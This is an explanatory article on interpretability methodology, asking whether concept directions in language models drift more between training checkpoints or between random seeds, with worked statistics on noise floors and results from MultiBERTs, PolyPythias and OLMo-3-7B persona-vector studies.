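# Do Concept Directions Change More Between Checkpoints or Between Random Seeds?

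## What are concept directions, checkpoints and seeds?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, either the next word or a word missing from the middle of a passage. It reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Many properties that people recognise in text, such as whether a review is positive or negative, correspond to directions in the space of activations, called concept directions. Moving an activation one way along the direction for sentiment makes it resemble the activation of a more positive text, and moving it the other way makes it resemble that of a more negative one.

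Researchers use concept directions to monitor what a model represents and to steer its output. They usually find a direction in a single trained model. But that model had different weights earlier in training, and it would have ended with different weights if training had started from different random numbers. A direction found in one set of weights may therefore not hold as well in another.

### The residual stream

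Almost all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the natural place to look for a concept is the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model stores for that token. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and of a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Following the definition in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the vector after layer ℓ is

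h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

where e is the embedding and a and m are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Since layers only add, h has the same length d at every layer, and one can ask the same question after each of them. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) does this, tracking layer by layer how well the stream separates two classes of text. So "the model's sentiment direction" is shorthand: there is a direction at each layer, and the choice of token matters too.

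Sentiment is the best-studied example. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that a single direction captures most of the feature across a range of models, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. To test whether the direction affects a model's output, the researchers removed it from the model's activations. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying examples from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of labelled sentences from film reviews. Removing the direction only at commas accounted for a 36% loss, because the models summarize a passage's sentiment at punctuation marks and names that have no sentiment themselves.

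### Two ways to find a direction

The simplest estimate of the sentiment direction is the difference of means. For example, researchers might record h at the last token of each of a thousand film reviews, half positive and half negative, then subtract the average activation of the negative reviews from that of the positive ones. They often rescale the result to length one, since only the direction matters.

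The other common estimate comes from a probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the label from the activation. Its score for an activation h is w·h (the sum of the products of matching entries), and training adjusts the weights w so that positive reviews score high and negative ones low. The trained w is the estimate of the direction.

The difference of means and the weights of the best classifier often point in different directions, as an example with two numbers per activation shows. Suppose positive sentiment raises the first number by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Suppose also that something unrelated, such as review length, moves both numbers up and down together, with a correlation of 0.8. The best classifier then has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because it uses the second number, which carries no information about sentiment, to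 cancel noise in the first. The two estimates are about 39° apart, even though both are computed correctly from unlimited data on the same model.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) borrows two terms from neuroimaging. It calls a probe a filter, meaning the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, and the difference of means a pattern, meaning the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. The two are ends of a continuous family, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* moves between them by increasing a single regularisation setting. The same paper warns that a logistic-regression probe, the usual kind, can often separate the training classes perfectly when there are fewer examples than dimensions. With little regularisation, the probe then drifts toward the direction that leaves the widest gap between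 the classes, which depends on the few texts nearest the boundary.

This may partly explain why probe weights are less repeatable than mean differences. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) estimated the same direction twice in one unchanged model, using a different half of the data's topics each time, and repeated this over twenty splits. For English text in a model labelled E2B, read at the last token, the two mean differences agreed at 0.858 and the probe weights at only 0.516. The gap might narrow at layers better suited to probes, which the paper did not try. For Yoruba, neither method gave a repeatable direction in that model (0.105 and −0.016).

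Positive and negative reviews differ in topic, wording and audience as well as in sentiment, as *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so any direction fitted to them also reflects some of those other differences. When a task has more than two labels, a probe has a weight vector for each label. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) treat those vectors together as a subspace, a flat slice of the activation space, and compare subspaces instead of single directions. Their probe also reads a learned weighted average of all the layers rather than a single layer.

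### Checkpoints and seeds

At each training step, the model processes one batch of text and its weights change slightly. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step. Each checkpoint is a working model, so researchers can feed it the same thousand reviews and compute a sentiment direction for it. The checkpoint at step 0 is the untrained network.

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. A program run twice with the same seed makes the same random choices. In language model training, the random choices that matter here are the starting weights and the order of the training text. Two training runs that differ only in their seed usually produce models that perform about equally well, but nothing makes those models represent sentiment along the same coordinates.

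The methods used to find concept directions can have their own random seeds, which are easy to confuse with the model's. Training a probe on a finished model can involve random choices, such as the probe's starting weights and the order of the examples. So can training a sparse dictionary (often a "sparse autoencoder"), a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list of directions. Two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds can list different directions. Comparing them shows how much the dictionary method varies, but not what would change if the language model were trained again. The difference of means involves no training, so it has no seed and varies only with the choice of texts.

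### MultiBERTs

Measuring the effect of a model's seed requires training the same model several times, which few groups pay to do. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) at Google released 25 versions of BERT-base, a model from 2018 that learns by filling in masked words. Each run lasted two million steps, with 256 sequences per step, on English Wikipedia and a corpus of books. Changing the seed always changed both the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

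For 20 of the 25 runs, only the final model is available. The other five have 28 checkpoints each, one every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and one every 100,000 steps after that. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues count 29 checkpoints per run, presumably because they include the untrained step-0 model, whose model card is Google's *MultiBERTs, Intermediate Checkpoint*.

The earliest trained MultiBERTs checkpoint is at step 20,000, 1% of the way through training, and by then the models already hold close to their final amount of information for many linguistic tasks. Müller-Eberstein's *EarlyBERTs* adds 31 checkpoints between steps 10 and 40,000 for each of the five runs, from new training that began at the original step-0 weights. Google never published its training text, so the new runs used a public reconstruction of it. An EarlyBERTs model and a MultiBERTs model at step 20,000 therefore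 share their starting weights but were trained on slightly different data, so the two sets should not be combined into a single run.

### PolyPythias

Pythia is a family of models that EleutherAI, an open research group, built for studying how models change during training. Unlike BERT, these models predict the next token, as chatbots do. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new training runs to the original run for each of the five smallest sizes, giving ten seeds per size and fifty runs in all. Every run covers 143,000 steps and about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a large English text collection. Each has 154 checkpoints: step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to the end.

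| Model | Layers | Length of the residual-stream vector | Runs with different seeds | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (MultiBERTs) | 12 | 768 | 25 | 28 for five runs, final model only for the rest |
| Pythia 14M | 6 | 128 | 10 | 154 |
| Pythia 31M | 6 | 256 | 10 | 154 |
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 | 10 | 154 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 | 10, plus six special runs | 154 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 10 | 154 |

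Step numbers are not comparable between PolyPythias and MultiBERTs. A PolyPythias step covers 2,097,152 tokens, while a MultiBERTs step covers at most 131,072 (256 sequences of 512 tokens), a sixteenth as many. The earliest trained MultiBERTs checkpoint has been trained on roughly as many tokens as a Pythia run at step 1,250, by which point PolyPythias offers a dozen checkpoints.

In PolyPythias, too, the ordinary seed changes the starting weights and both the order and contents of the training sequences. The contents change because the training code shuffles the documents before packing them end to end into sequences of 2,049 tokens. A short recipe might share a sequence with half a legal opinion in one run and with computer code in another. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore use the term "batch composition" where others would say "data order".

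Six released runs separate the effect of starting weights from that of data order, though only at 160M. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* lists three "data-seed" models, which keep the starting weights fixed and change the data order, and three "weight-seed" models, which do the reverse. According to the notes in EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection, each differs from the original 160M model in that one respect. Counting the original, four runs share starting weights and four share a data order. The sample is small, but it allows a direct test of whether starting weights or data order matters. Pythia Paths, an unofficial guide to the suite, says the public runs cannot separate weights from data, which is true of the main fifty but not of these six.

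Until 27 February 2026, the download address for *Pythia-14M* held a model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, with repeated documents removed, according to EleutherAI's model card. Pythia Paths reports the same mix-up at 31M and traces the archived seed-0 evaluations for both sizes to the deduplicated models. Seeds 1 to 9 used the standard Pile. If this is right, any older comparison of seed 0 with another seed at 14M or 31M mixes a change of data with a change of seed. Leaving out seed 0 at those sizes or using the corrected model avoids the problem.

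In the 410M runs with seeds 3 and 4, the loss spiked during training and accuracy fell well below that of the other eight runs. A seed-to-seed average that includes these two runs partly measures failed training.

The models in both suites are small by current standards. The largest PolyPythias model has 410 million parameters, and van der Wal and colleagues stopped there because of computing cost. They knew of one multi-seed set with larger models, ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model by Madaan and colleagues, but its checkpoints were not public when they wrote. Applying the two suites' results about concept directions to models hundreds of times larger is an extrapolation.

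### The two comparisons

Let v(s, t) be the sentiment direction in the run with seed s at step t. Drift is the change from v(s, t) to v(s, t′) between two steps of the same run. The seed-to-seed difference is the gap between v(s, t) and v(s′, t), which come from different runs at the same step. One model size in PolyPythias has ten seeds with checkpoints at 154 steps, so there are 45 pairs of seeds to compare at every step. MultiBERTs has 300 pairs at the final step but only ten at each earlier checkpoint, because only five runs have checkpoints there.

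The two comparisons are not quite symmetrical, because the drift between checkpoints depends on how far apart in training they are, and the experimenter chooses that distance. One would expect hardly any drift between steps 142,000 and 143,000 of a Pythia run, and a great deal between steps 1,000 and 143,000. Steps 142,000 and 143,000 come at the end of the schedule, when the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, is near its lowest. Whether a direction changes more between checkpoints or between seeds therefore depends on the stretch of training being compared.

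Seeds have no comparable setting to adjust, but comparing two seeds at the same step means something different as training goes on. At step 1,000, two ordinary PolyPythias runs have each processed less than 1% of their training text, and mostly different documents. By step 143,000, both have processed roughly the whole Pile, in different orders.

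## How can one tell whether a direction has really changed?

Two estimates of a concept direction almost never agree exactly, even in one unchanged model. Interpreting a similarity score between two checkpoints or two seeds therefore requires knowing the score that unrelated directions would get (the chance level) and how much two estimates of an unchanged direction disagree (the noise floor). Without both, a cosine of 0.33 could mean a large change or none at all.

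### Cosine similarity

The usual measure for two single directions u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The two estimates 39° apart in the two-number example above have a cosine similarity of 0.78. Because the calculation divides by the lengths, the result does not depend on them. If a sentiment direction doubles in length between two checkpoints but keeps its orientation, the cosine similarity between the two versions is still 1.

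Cosine similarity compares two vectors entry by entry. Suppose a second model stores the same 768 numbers as the first, but in a shuffled order. The cosine between the two models' sentiment directions would be close to zero, although a probe retrained on the second model would work just as well. So when the cosine between two seeds is low, the directions might still be similar after alignment, such as a rotation of one model's activations.

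The expected absolute cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is about √(2/(πd)). In 768 dimensions this chance level is 0.029, which corresponds to an angle of about 88°. Rotating the space doesn't change the cosine, so we can assume that one direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first entry of the other direction, a random vector of length one. Its d squared entries add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. When d is large, the entry approximately follows a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation 1/√d, and the average absolute value of such a curve is √(2/π) times its standard deviation.

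| Length of activation (d) | Models | Expected absolute cosine | 95% of random pairs lie within | Chance angle for two 17-class probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Pythia 14M | 0.071 | ±0.17 | about 72° |
| 256 | Pythia 31M | 0.050 | ±0.12 | about 77° |
| 512 | Pythia 70M | 0.035 | ±0.09 | about 81° |
| 768 | BERT-base, Pythia 160M | 0.029 | ±0.07 | about 83° |
| 1,024 | Pythia 410M | 0.025 | ±0.06 | about 84° |

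A cosine of 0.15 would be unremarkable in the smallest Pythia model but clear evidence of similarity in the largest. This assumes that all directions are equally likely. Real activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, so unrelated directions tend to be more similar than this assumption implies. If most of the variation in a 768-dimensional model is confined to the equivalent of 50 dimensions, two unrelated differences of means will typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.11. A researcher can measure this chance similarity by shuffling the positive and negative labels, computing a difference of means from each of two separate sets of reviews, and taking the cosine between them.

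### Subspace angles

To compare probes as subspaces, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues store the weights of a c-class probe as a matrix θ with d rows and c columns and compute an orthonormal basis Q for it, that is, a set of perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same space. For two probes A and B, they then compute

M = Q_Aᵀ Q_B

angles = arccos(singular values of M)

The entries of M are the cosines between the basis vectors of A and those of B. The largest singular value of M is the cosine of the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. The next singular value gives the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The angles are all 0° if the two spaces are identical and all 90° if they are perpendicular.

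The researchers chose subspace angles partly because calculating them requires only the two sets of weights. Some other common methods of comparing representations require both models to process the same inputs, which would rule out comparing a sentiment probe with a part-of-speech probe trained on other texts. Subspace angles also do not depend on how each probe scales or mixes its weight vectors.

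That freedom has drawbacks. If a second probe swapped the noun and verb weights, it would mislabel both, yet its subspace angle to the original would be 0°. When each probe has a single weight vector, the angle between a positive-sentiment direction and its opposite is also 0°. The measure also weights every dimension of the subspace equally, no matter how little the probe uses it.

A two-class sentiment probe of this kind has two weight vectors, one for positive and one for negative. Only the difference between them affects its predictions, so adding the same vector to both changes nothing. If two such probes agree perfectly on the difference but their remaining dimension is arbitrary, the formula gives angles of about 0° and 90°, which average 45°. Any single published number therefore summarizes several angles, and the mean can be very different from the maximum.

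Two random subspaces are closer together than two random directions, because a larger space has more chances to overlap. Each entry of M is roughly a random cosine, with an average square of 1/d. The c² squared entries sum to about c²/d, which is also the sum of the c squared singular values, so the root-mean-square singular value is about √(c/d). When c is fairly large but still small compared with d, the singular values follow a quarter-circle distribution between 0 and 2√(c/d), with a mean of 8/(3π), or about 0.85, times √(c/d).

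With 17 classes, as in a common set of part-of-speech tags, and 768 dimensions, the mean singular value expected by chance is 0.126, which corresponds to an angle of about 83°. Even by chance, the best-matched pair of directions would be only about 73° apart.

For Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' tasks, the same formula gives chance angles of about 77° for part-of-speech tagging (51 classes), 79° for syntactic dependencies (36 classes) and 75° for semantic tagging (69 classes). They report angles consistently above 80° between seeds. These angles show no detectable overlap in raw coordinates, and for these three tasks they are slightly larger than full random subspaces would produce.

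One possible reason is that their training method favours probes with few non-zero weights. A 51-class probe that effectively spans only 30 dimensions has a chance angle just above 80°. Another possibility is that their single number is not a plain mean. Either way, comparing each probe with random subspaces of the same effective size would be safer than using 90° for every task.

### Accuracy of a transferred probe

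Probe transfer tests whether a direction still works. A researcher trains a probe on one checkpoint, applies it unchanged to activations from another, and compares its accuracy with that of a probe retrained on the second checkpoint. The retrained probe shows how well a linear classifier can read the concept there. Without it, a low transfer score could mean either that the direction moved or that the second checkpoint represents the concept poorly. On a balanced set of positive and negative reviews, chance accuracy is 50%, so a transferred probe that scores 70% when the retrained one scores 90% has kept half of the accuracy above chance.

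The starting point can be higher for other tasks. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probes on untrained networks scored above 60% macro-F1, an average of per-class scores, for parts of speech and coreference (whether words refer to the same thing). They suggest that the probes memorised each word's embedding, which is random but fixed. If a transferred probe scores 60% on those tasks, the score may therefore reflect very little that the model learned.

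Accuracy also tolerates large changes in direction. Consider an invented model with 768-number activations. Let v be the true difference of means for sentiment, with length |v| = 2. Let Σ be the covariance within a class, which records how activations vary among reviews with the same label, and let its trace tr(Σ), the total variance over all 768 numbers, be 400. If both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance, a direction w with the best threshold has accuracy

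Φ( w·v / (2√(wᵀΣw)) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the variance is spread evenly, the true direction classifies 92% of reviews correctly. A direction 60° away from it still manages 76%. Someone looking only at that second figure could easily conclude that the direction had changed modestly.

A drop in probe accuracy can also wrongly suggest that a direction has changed. A probe compares its score w·h with a threshold. If training shifts every activation by the same amount along w, all the reviews may land on the positive side of the old threshold, and accuracy falls to 50% although the direction has not moved. Refitting only the threshold on the second checkpoint distinguishes this failure from a real rotation.

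Van der Wal and colleagues applied the same probing method to seven tasks in PolyPythias and found that the angles between consecutive checkpoints did not directly track the probes' F1 scores. The directions changed a lot early in training, while scores were improving. Later changes were smaller, but scores sometimes got worse, notably in the 14M model. The probes were retrained at every checkpoint, so a stable F1 score shows that the information remains readable, perhaps along a different direction.

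### Different directions with equal accuracy

A difference of means and a probe trained on the same activations can classify almost equally well and still point in very different directions. Suppose an activation has two independent numbers. Positive reviews average 1 higher than negative ones on the first number and 0.03 higher on the second, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 within each class. The difference of means is (1, 0.03), almost entirely along the first number.

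The best linear classifier divides each difference in means by that number's variance, so its weights are proportional to (1, 3). This direction is 70° from the difference in means, yet its accuracy is 69.9%, compared with 69.2% for the difference in means. The accuracies are close because the second number varies so little that even a large weight on it hardly affects the score.

This is also why probe weights can be hard to reproduce. With 100 reviews per class, the estimated gap of 0.03 on the second number has a standard error of about 0.014, so the weight of 3 could easily have been 1.6 or 4.4. Probes with those two weights would be 19° apart but make nearly the same predictions. A model with hundreds of numbers per activation has many such directions in which activations vary little.

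Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that several methods, including logistic regression and the difference of means, converged towards similar directions in their experiments. But these two methods can also give different directions, so a comparison between checkpoints and seeds should use the same estimator, with the same settings, for both.

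### The noise floor for a difference of means

One advantage of the difference of means is that its noise floor is easy to calculate. With n examples per class, each class average differs from the true average by a random error with mean squared length tr(Σ)/n. The mean squared errors of the two classes add, so the estimated direction is v plus a random error with mean squared length 2·tr(Σ)/n.

Now make two estimates from separate sets of examples. Their errors are independent and cancel on average in the dot product, which leaves about |v|². In the lengths the errors do not cancel, so each estimate has a squared length of about |v|² + 2·tr(Σ)/n. Dividing gives

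cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + ρ), where ρ = 2·tr(Σ) / (n|v|²)

In the invented model, 100 reviews per class give ρ = 2 and an expected cosine of 0.33 (about 71°) between two estimates of a direction that has not changed. The expected cosine rises to 0.83 (34°) with 1,000 reviews per class and to 0.98 with 10,000. If a study used 100 reviews per class and found a cosine of 0.33 between two checkpoints, its result would match what we would expect if the model had not changed.

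Even the 1,000-review estimates classify about 90% of reviews correctly, against 92% for the true direction, so a direction can classify well and still be imprecise. The formula can also be used to estimate ρ from the measured agreement. The English difference-of-means directions in the E2B model agreed at 0.858 between halves of the data, which implies a ρ of about 0.17 for each half. If sampling error were the only cause of the disagreement, using all the data would halve ρ and raise the expected agreement to about 0.92.

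Wenkmann and Garreau tested this kind of scaling on concept activation vectors, which are concept directions found by comparing examples of a concept with random examples. They drew between 10 and 300 random examples, computed 50 directions at each sample size and measured how much the directions varied. They repeated this for image, tabular, text and combined image-text models, including a BERT sentiment classifier and a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. The variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, for both probes and the difference of means. On their tabular data, the difference of means varied least for a given amount of computation.

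Their formula for the difference of means is tr(Σ)/N, without the factor of 2, because they kept the concept examples fixed and resampled only the random ones. Their figures therefore omit the error from the choice of concept examples.

A direction can be repeatable and still inaccurate. In the invented model, using the same 50 positive reviews and an unlimited supply of negative ones would produce nearly identical directions every time. Their cosine with the true direction would be only about 0.58, because the 50 reviews contribute the same error to every run.

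The choice of dataset can also change a direction, and a larger sample does not fix this. Wenkmann and Garreau cite Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), who found that directions for the same concept learned from different datasets can have low cosine similarity. The noise-floor formula assumes that both samples come from the same pool of texts, but switching from film reviews to restaurant reviews may change v itself.

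Measures computed from a direction also need their own noise floors. Wenkmann and Garreau studied a score defined as the share of inputs for which moving along the direction raises a classifier's output. In most of their settings, the direction became more stable as N grew, but the score's variance stayed roughly constant. They attribute this largely to borderline inputs, which switch sides after tiny changes. Averaging the score over several independent runs did reduce the variance. Transferred accuracy also depends on which side of a boundary each input falls, so it is safer to estimate its error by repeating the measurement than to infer it from the direction's error.

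There is no equally simple formula for trained probes, and the practical method is to train several on the same checkpoint. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained 2,610 probes, one for each of nine tasks on each of 290 models, so they had no repeated probes from which to measure a noise floor. Their smallest angles between consecutive late checkpoints, around 5° for some tasks, suggest that the noise floor can be low when the examples stay the same. It might well be higher with separate sets of examples.

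### Correcting for noise with split halves

A researcher who has the labelled texts can estimate the noise and correct for it. Split the examples in each class into two halves, 1 and 2, and compute a direction from each half at both checkpoints, A and B. The agreement between the two halves at one checkpoint, r_A or r_B, measures reliability there. The agreement between half 1 at checkpoint A and half 2 at checkpoint B combines noise with real drift. Dividing removes the part due to noise:

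corrected cosine = cos(A₁, B₂) / √(r_A · r_B)

Suppose the invented model has 1,000 reviews per class, so each half has 500. Then ρ is 0.4 for a half, and r is about 0.71 at each checkpoint. If the cosine between the direction from one half at the first checkpoint and the direction from the other half at the second is 0.50, the corrected value is 0.70. The correction reduces the angle from 60° to about 46°, so the direction has moved, but by less than the raw 60°. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses the data more fully.

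The correction works only with reliable estimates, and the Yoruba directions in the E2B model are too unreliable for it. The mean differences have an agreement of 0.105, and dividing by that would magnify every error almost tenfold. The probe's agreement is negative, so the correction would be meaningless. When both reliabilities are high, however, noise cannot explain a cosine near zero. For example, a measured value of 0.02 is still only about 0.03 after dividing by 0.71.

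Using different halves at A and B is essential, because the errors in the two directions are not independent if the same thousand reviews are run through both checkpoints. If the positive reviews happen to be longer than the negative ones, both estimates will include some of the model's response to length. Checkpoints close in training represent length in much the same way, so the two errors point in similar directions and increase the cosine.

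Using the same reviews at both checkpoints can make a large change in direction look much smaller. Suppose that in the invented model the true sentiment direction rotates by 90° between two checkpoints, so the true cosine is 0, while everything else about the activations stays the same. With the same 100 reviews per class at both checkpoints, the shared error adds 8 to the dot product, and the squared length of each estimate is 4 + 8 = 12. The expected cosine is then 0.67, whereas separate reviews would give 0.

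Models trained from different seeds store unrelated information in corresponding coordinates, so reusing the same reviews should inflate their raw cosine much less than it inflates the cosine between two checkpoints of one run. The reuse therefore makes drift look smaller than it is, including relative to the difference between seeds. Estimating the two directions from separate halves of the reviews removes this bias from both comparisons. Separating other sources of variation, such as the model's seed and the probe's seed, takes a more elaborate design.

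### Dictionaries retrained on the same model

Sparse dictionaries also need a noise floor, because their results vary with the dictionary's own seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) retrained dictionaries of three widths (the number of directions in each dictionary). They paired directions one to one between the original and retrained dictionaries and counted a pair as a match if its cosine was at least 0.7.

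| Width | Matched directions | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

These matches are not due to chance. The activations had 3,072 dimensions, and the highest cosine expected between random directions is about 0.11, even among the billion or so possible pairs at the largest width. But 0.7 is a loose standard, since two directions that only just match are about 46° apart. Some of the decline may also come from the limit on how many directions could be used to reconstruct each text, which was 32 for the two smaller dictionaries and 64 for the largest.

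Peng and colleagues offer a theory that fits the decline. They argue that a dictionary reliably finds the most common features in its training data, and that larger dictionaries add a growing number of rare ones. In their tests, common features were more likely to have a match in every larger dictionary. But those tests compared dictionaries of different widths, so they do not by themselves show that rare features cause the disagreement between seeds. The dictionaries were also trained on embeddings that represent a whole text as one vector, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

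Very small dictionaries can be much more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 15 directions on activations averaged over sentences from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They retrained it with five seeds and compared all ten pairs. On average, 93.3% of the directions matched at a cosine above 0.7, and the mean cosine was 0.886. They contrast this with the roughly 30% that Paulo and Belrose reported for large dictionaries. That 30% and Peng and colleagues' 54.5% don't measure the same quantity, because the models, data and dictionary widths differ.

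When Peng and colleagues retrained a dictionary on one unchanged model, 45.5% of the directions had no match. So if a researcher trained a new 32,768-wide dictionary at each of two checkpoints and half the directions matched, that would be weak evidence of drift.

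## How far does a direction move within one training run?

Within one run, a concept direction moves quickly early and much more slowly near the end. The best measurements come from probes on MultiBERTs and PolyPythias. Studies of larger models also compare early directions with the final one and test whether an early direction still works at later checkpoints.

### Nine tasks in MultiBERTs

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed each checkpoint for nine kinds of information: parts of speech, syntactic dependencies, semantic tags, named entities, coreference, topic, sentiment, question answering and whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each word piece, the probe's learned average of the layers is

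h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

The probe multiplies h by the weight matrix θ to get a score for each class. Training fits θ and the layer weights α together.

The training loss is a codelength, the number of bits needed to send someone all the correct labels if they already have the activations:

L = −E[Σ log₂ p(y|x)] + KL(β‖γ)

The first term is the codelength of the labels given the probe's predictions, which is short when the predictions are good. The second is the codelength of the probe itself, measured by how far β, the learned distribution over probe weights, is from γ, a fixed distribution that gives more probability to weights near zero. A short total codelength therefore means that a simple probe can predict the labels well.

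The researchers compared each probe's subspace with the one from the previous checkpoint of the same run. The angles between them were particularly large after the first 100 steps and then shrank until about step 1,000. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when probe scores improved fastest, the subspaces moved steadily, by around 45° per checkpoint. By the end of training, the angle had fallen to 5°–20°, depending on the task.

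The subspaces kept moving after the scores had levelled off. Part-of-speech scores had nearly converged by step 10,000, but the codelength continued to fall, so some of the later movement made the information easier to read and was not just noise from retraining the probe.

Some of the measured movement may come from changes in how the probes weight the layers. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the probes for every task shifted their weight towards the lower half of the network, then back up until around step 10,000. The tasks continued to separate up to step 500,000, with topic moving to lower layers and sentiment to higher ones. If the sentiment probe's weight moves from layer 6 to layer 9, its subspace can change even if the sentiment direction at each layer stays the same. Probing a fixed layer would avoid this ambiguity but could miss a concept that moved to another layer.

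The curve also has a break at step 20,000, where the checkpoints switch from EarlyBERTs to Google's. The subspaces of the two versions of the model at that step are around 60° apart. That angle comes from their different training text, so it does not belong in the drift curve.

### Seven tasks in PolyPythias

Van der Wal and colleagues used the same probe on PolyPythias, leaving out question answering and logical inference. The angle between consecutive checkpoints rose until about step 1,000, peaked near step 2,000, stayed high until about step 10,000 and then fell to around 20° at the end of training. The curves had much the same shape at all five model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.94 between sizes.

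The researchers computed each angle between two checkpoints of the same run, then averaged over the ten seeds at each size. A final value of 20° means that a typical run's probe subspace moves by 20° in the last thousand steps. These figures don't measure the distance between different runs' subspaces. Two runs' subspaces could each move 20° per thousand steps while staying perpendicular to each other.

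The same caution applies to the paper's statement that token representations "remain similar across seeds". Its evidence is that probe scores, codelengths and rates of movement follow similar curves in different runs. The narrow band around each curve shows that the runs change at a similar speed.

A small angle between neighbouring checkpoints does not limit how far a direction moves in total. Suppose a sentiment direction turns by 20° between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, each time towards a new random direction. Its cosine with the starting direction is multiplied by about 0.94 (cos 20°) at each step, so it is about 0.54 (57°) after ten steps and below 0.1 after forty. If the 20° instead came entirely from the noise of retraining the probe, two checkpoints forty steps apart would also differ by 20°. Neighbouring checkpoints differ by the same angle in both cases, so distinguishing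 the cases requires comparing distant checkpoints.

### Checkpoint spacing and the learning rate

Uneven checkpoint spacing distorts the two curves in different ways. MultiBERTs has 29 checkpoints in the first 20,000 steps, about 700 steps apart on average, while its last checkpoints are 100,000 steps apart. The angle between consecutive checkpoints falls from 45° to between 5° and 20°, even though the last gaps are over a hundred times longer. The direction's movement per step therefore slows much more than the angles alone suggest.

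In PolyPythias, the gaps between checkpoints keep doubling until step 512, so the rise in angle up to step 1,000 partly reflects longer gaps. The gaps are constant after step 1,000, so their length cannot explain the later fall. But each gap adds a smaller share to the training done so far, because the thousand steps before step 2,000 double the amount of text the model has seen, while the last thousand add 0.7%. Comparing checkpoints at each doubling of training would probably show a much gentler decline.

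The effect of the learning rate is harder to separate out. Pythia's learning rate rises during a short warm-up and then falls along a cosine curve. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the angle roughly follows this schedule and peaks at the end of the warm-up. Directions would therefore move less late in training even if the model's representation of the concept were still far from settled.

In MultiBERTs, the size of the changes matches the learning rate less closely. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report that some large changes came while the learning rate was low and some small ones while it was high, so the schedule is probably only part of the explanation. Training a model with a constant learning rate would test this directly.

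A falling learning rate slows each run late in training, but it doesn't make runs with different seeds more alike. Late drift therefore looks small compared with the differences between seeds.

### Persona vectors in OLMo-3-7B

The probe studies compare neighbouring checkpoints. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) also compares each checkpoint with the final one. It studies persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits, for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens.

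At each checkpoint, the researchers had the model continue short texts about a character called Alex, whom the prompt described as having either the trait or its opposite. Another language model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and showed the intended character. The persona vector is the difference between the two sets' mean activations at layer 16 or 20, averaged over the generated tokens.

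The method first produced a usable vector after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Its cosine with the vector from the end of pretraining was about 0.3, and this cosine rose steadily at later checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints had similar vectors throughout, with the largest changes early on. Some early checkpoints were only about 8 billion tokens apart, while one late pair was almost 3 trillion apart, so here too the change per token slowed more than the comparison between neighbours suggests.

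OLMo-3-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions have an expected absolute cosine of 0.012. A cosine of 0.3 between the early and final vectors is about 24 times that. If most of the variation were confined to the equivalent of 50 dimensions, 95% of unrelated pairs would fall within ±0.28, and 0.3 would be only just outside that range. The early vector is probably related to the final one, but how far 0.3 exceeds chance depends on how evenly the activations vary across dimensions.

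Sampling noise probably makes the early vectors look more different from the final one than they are. Each vector starts from at most 100 continuations per character description, and the share that passes the filter generally rises during pretraining, so early vectors average over fewer texts. If 20 continuations pass at an early checkpoint and 72 at the end, the mean squared error of the early averages is 3.6 times as large, assuming the same spread of activations. The cosine with the final vector could then rise during training even if the underlying direction did not change.

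Each checkpoint also writes the texts its vector is computed from, so the texts change along with the model. Sadism (harm done for pleasure) became more common in the "evil" continuations early in the tracked period, so some of the movement in the evil vector may reflect different stories about Alex. Running one fixed set of texts through every checkpoint would remove this source of change.

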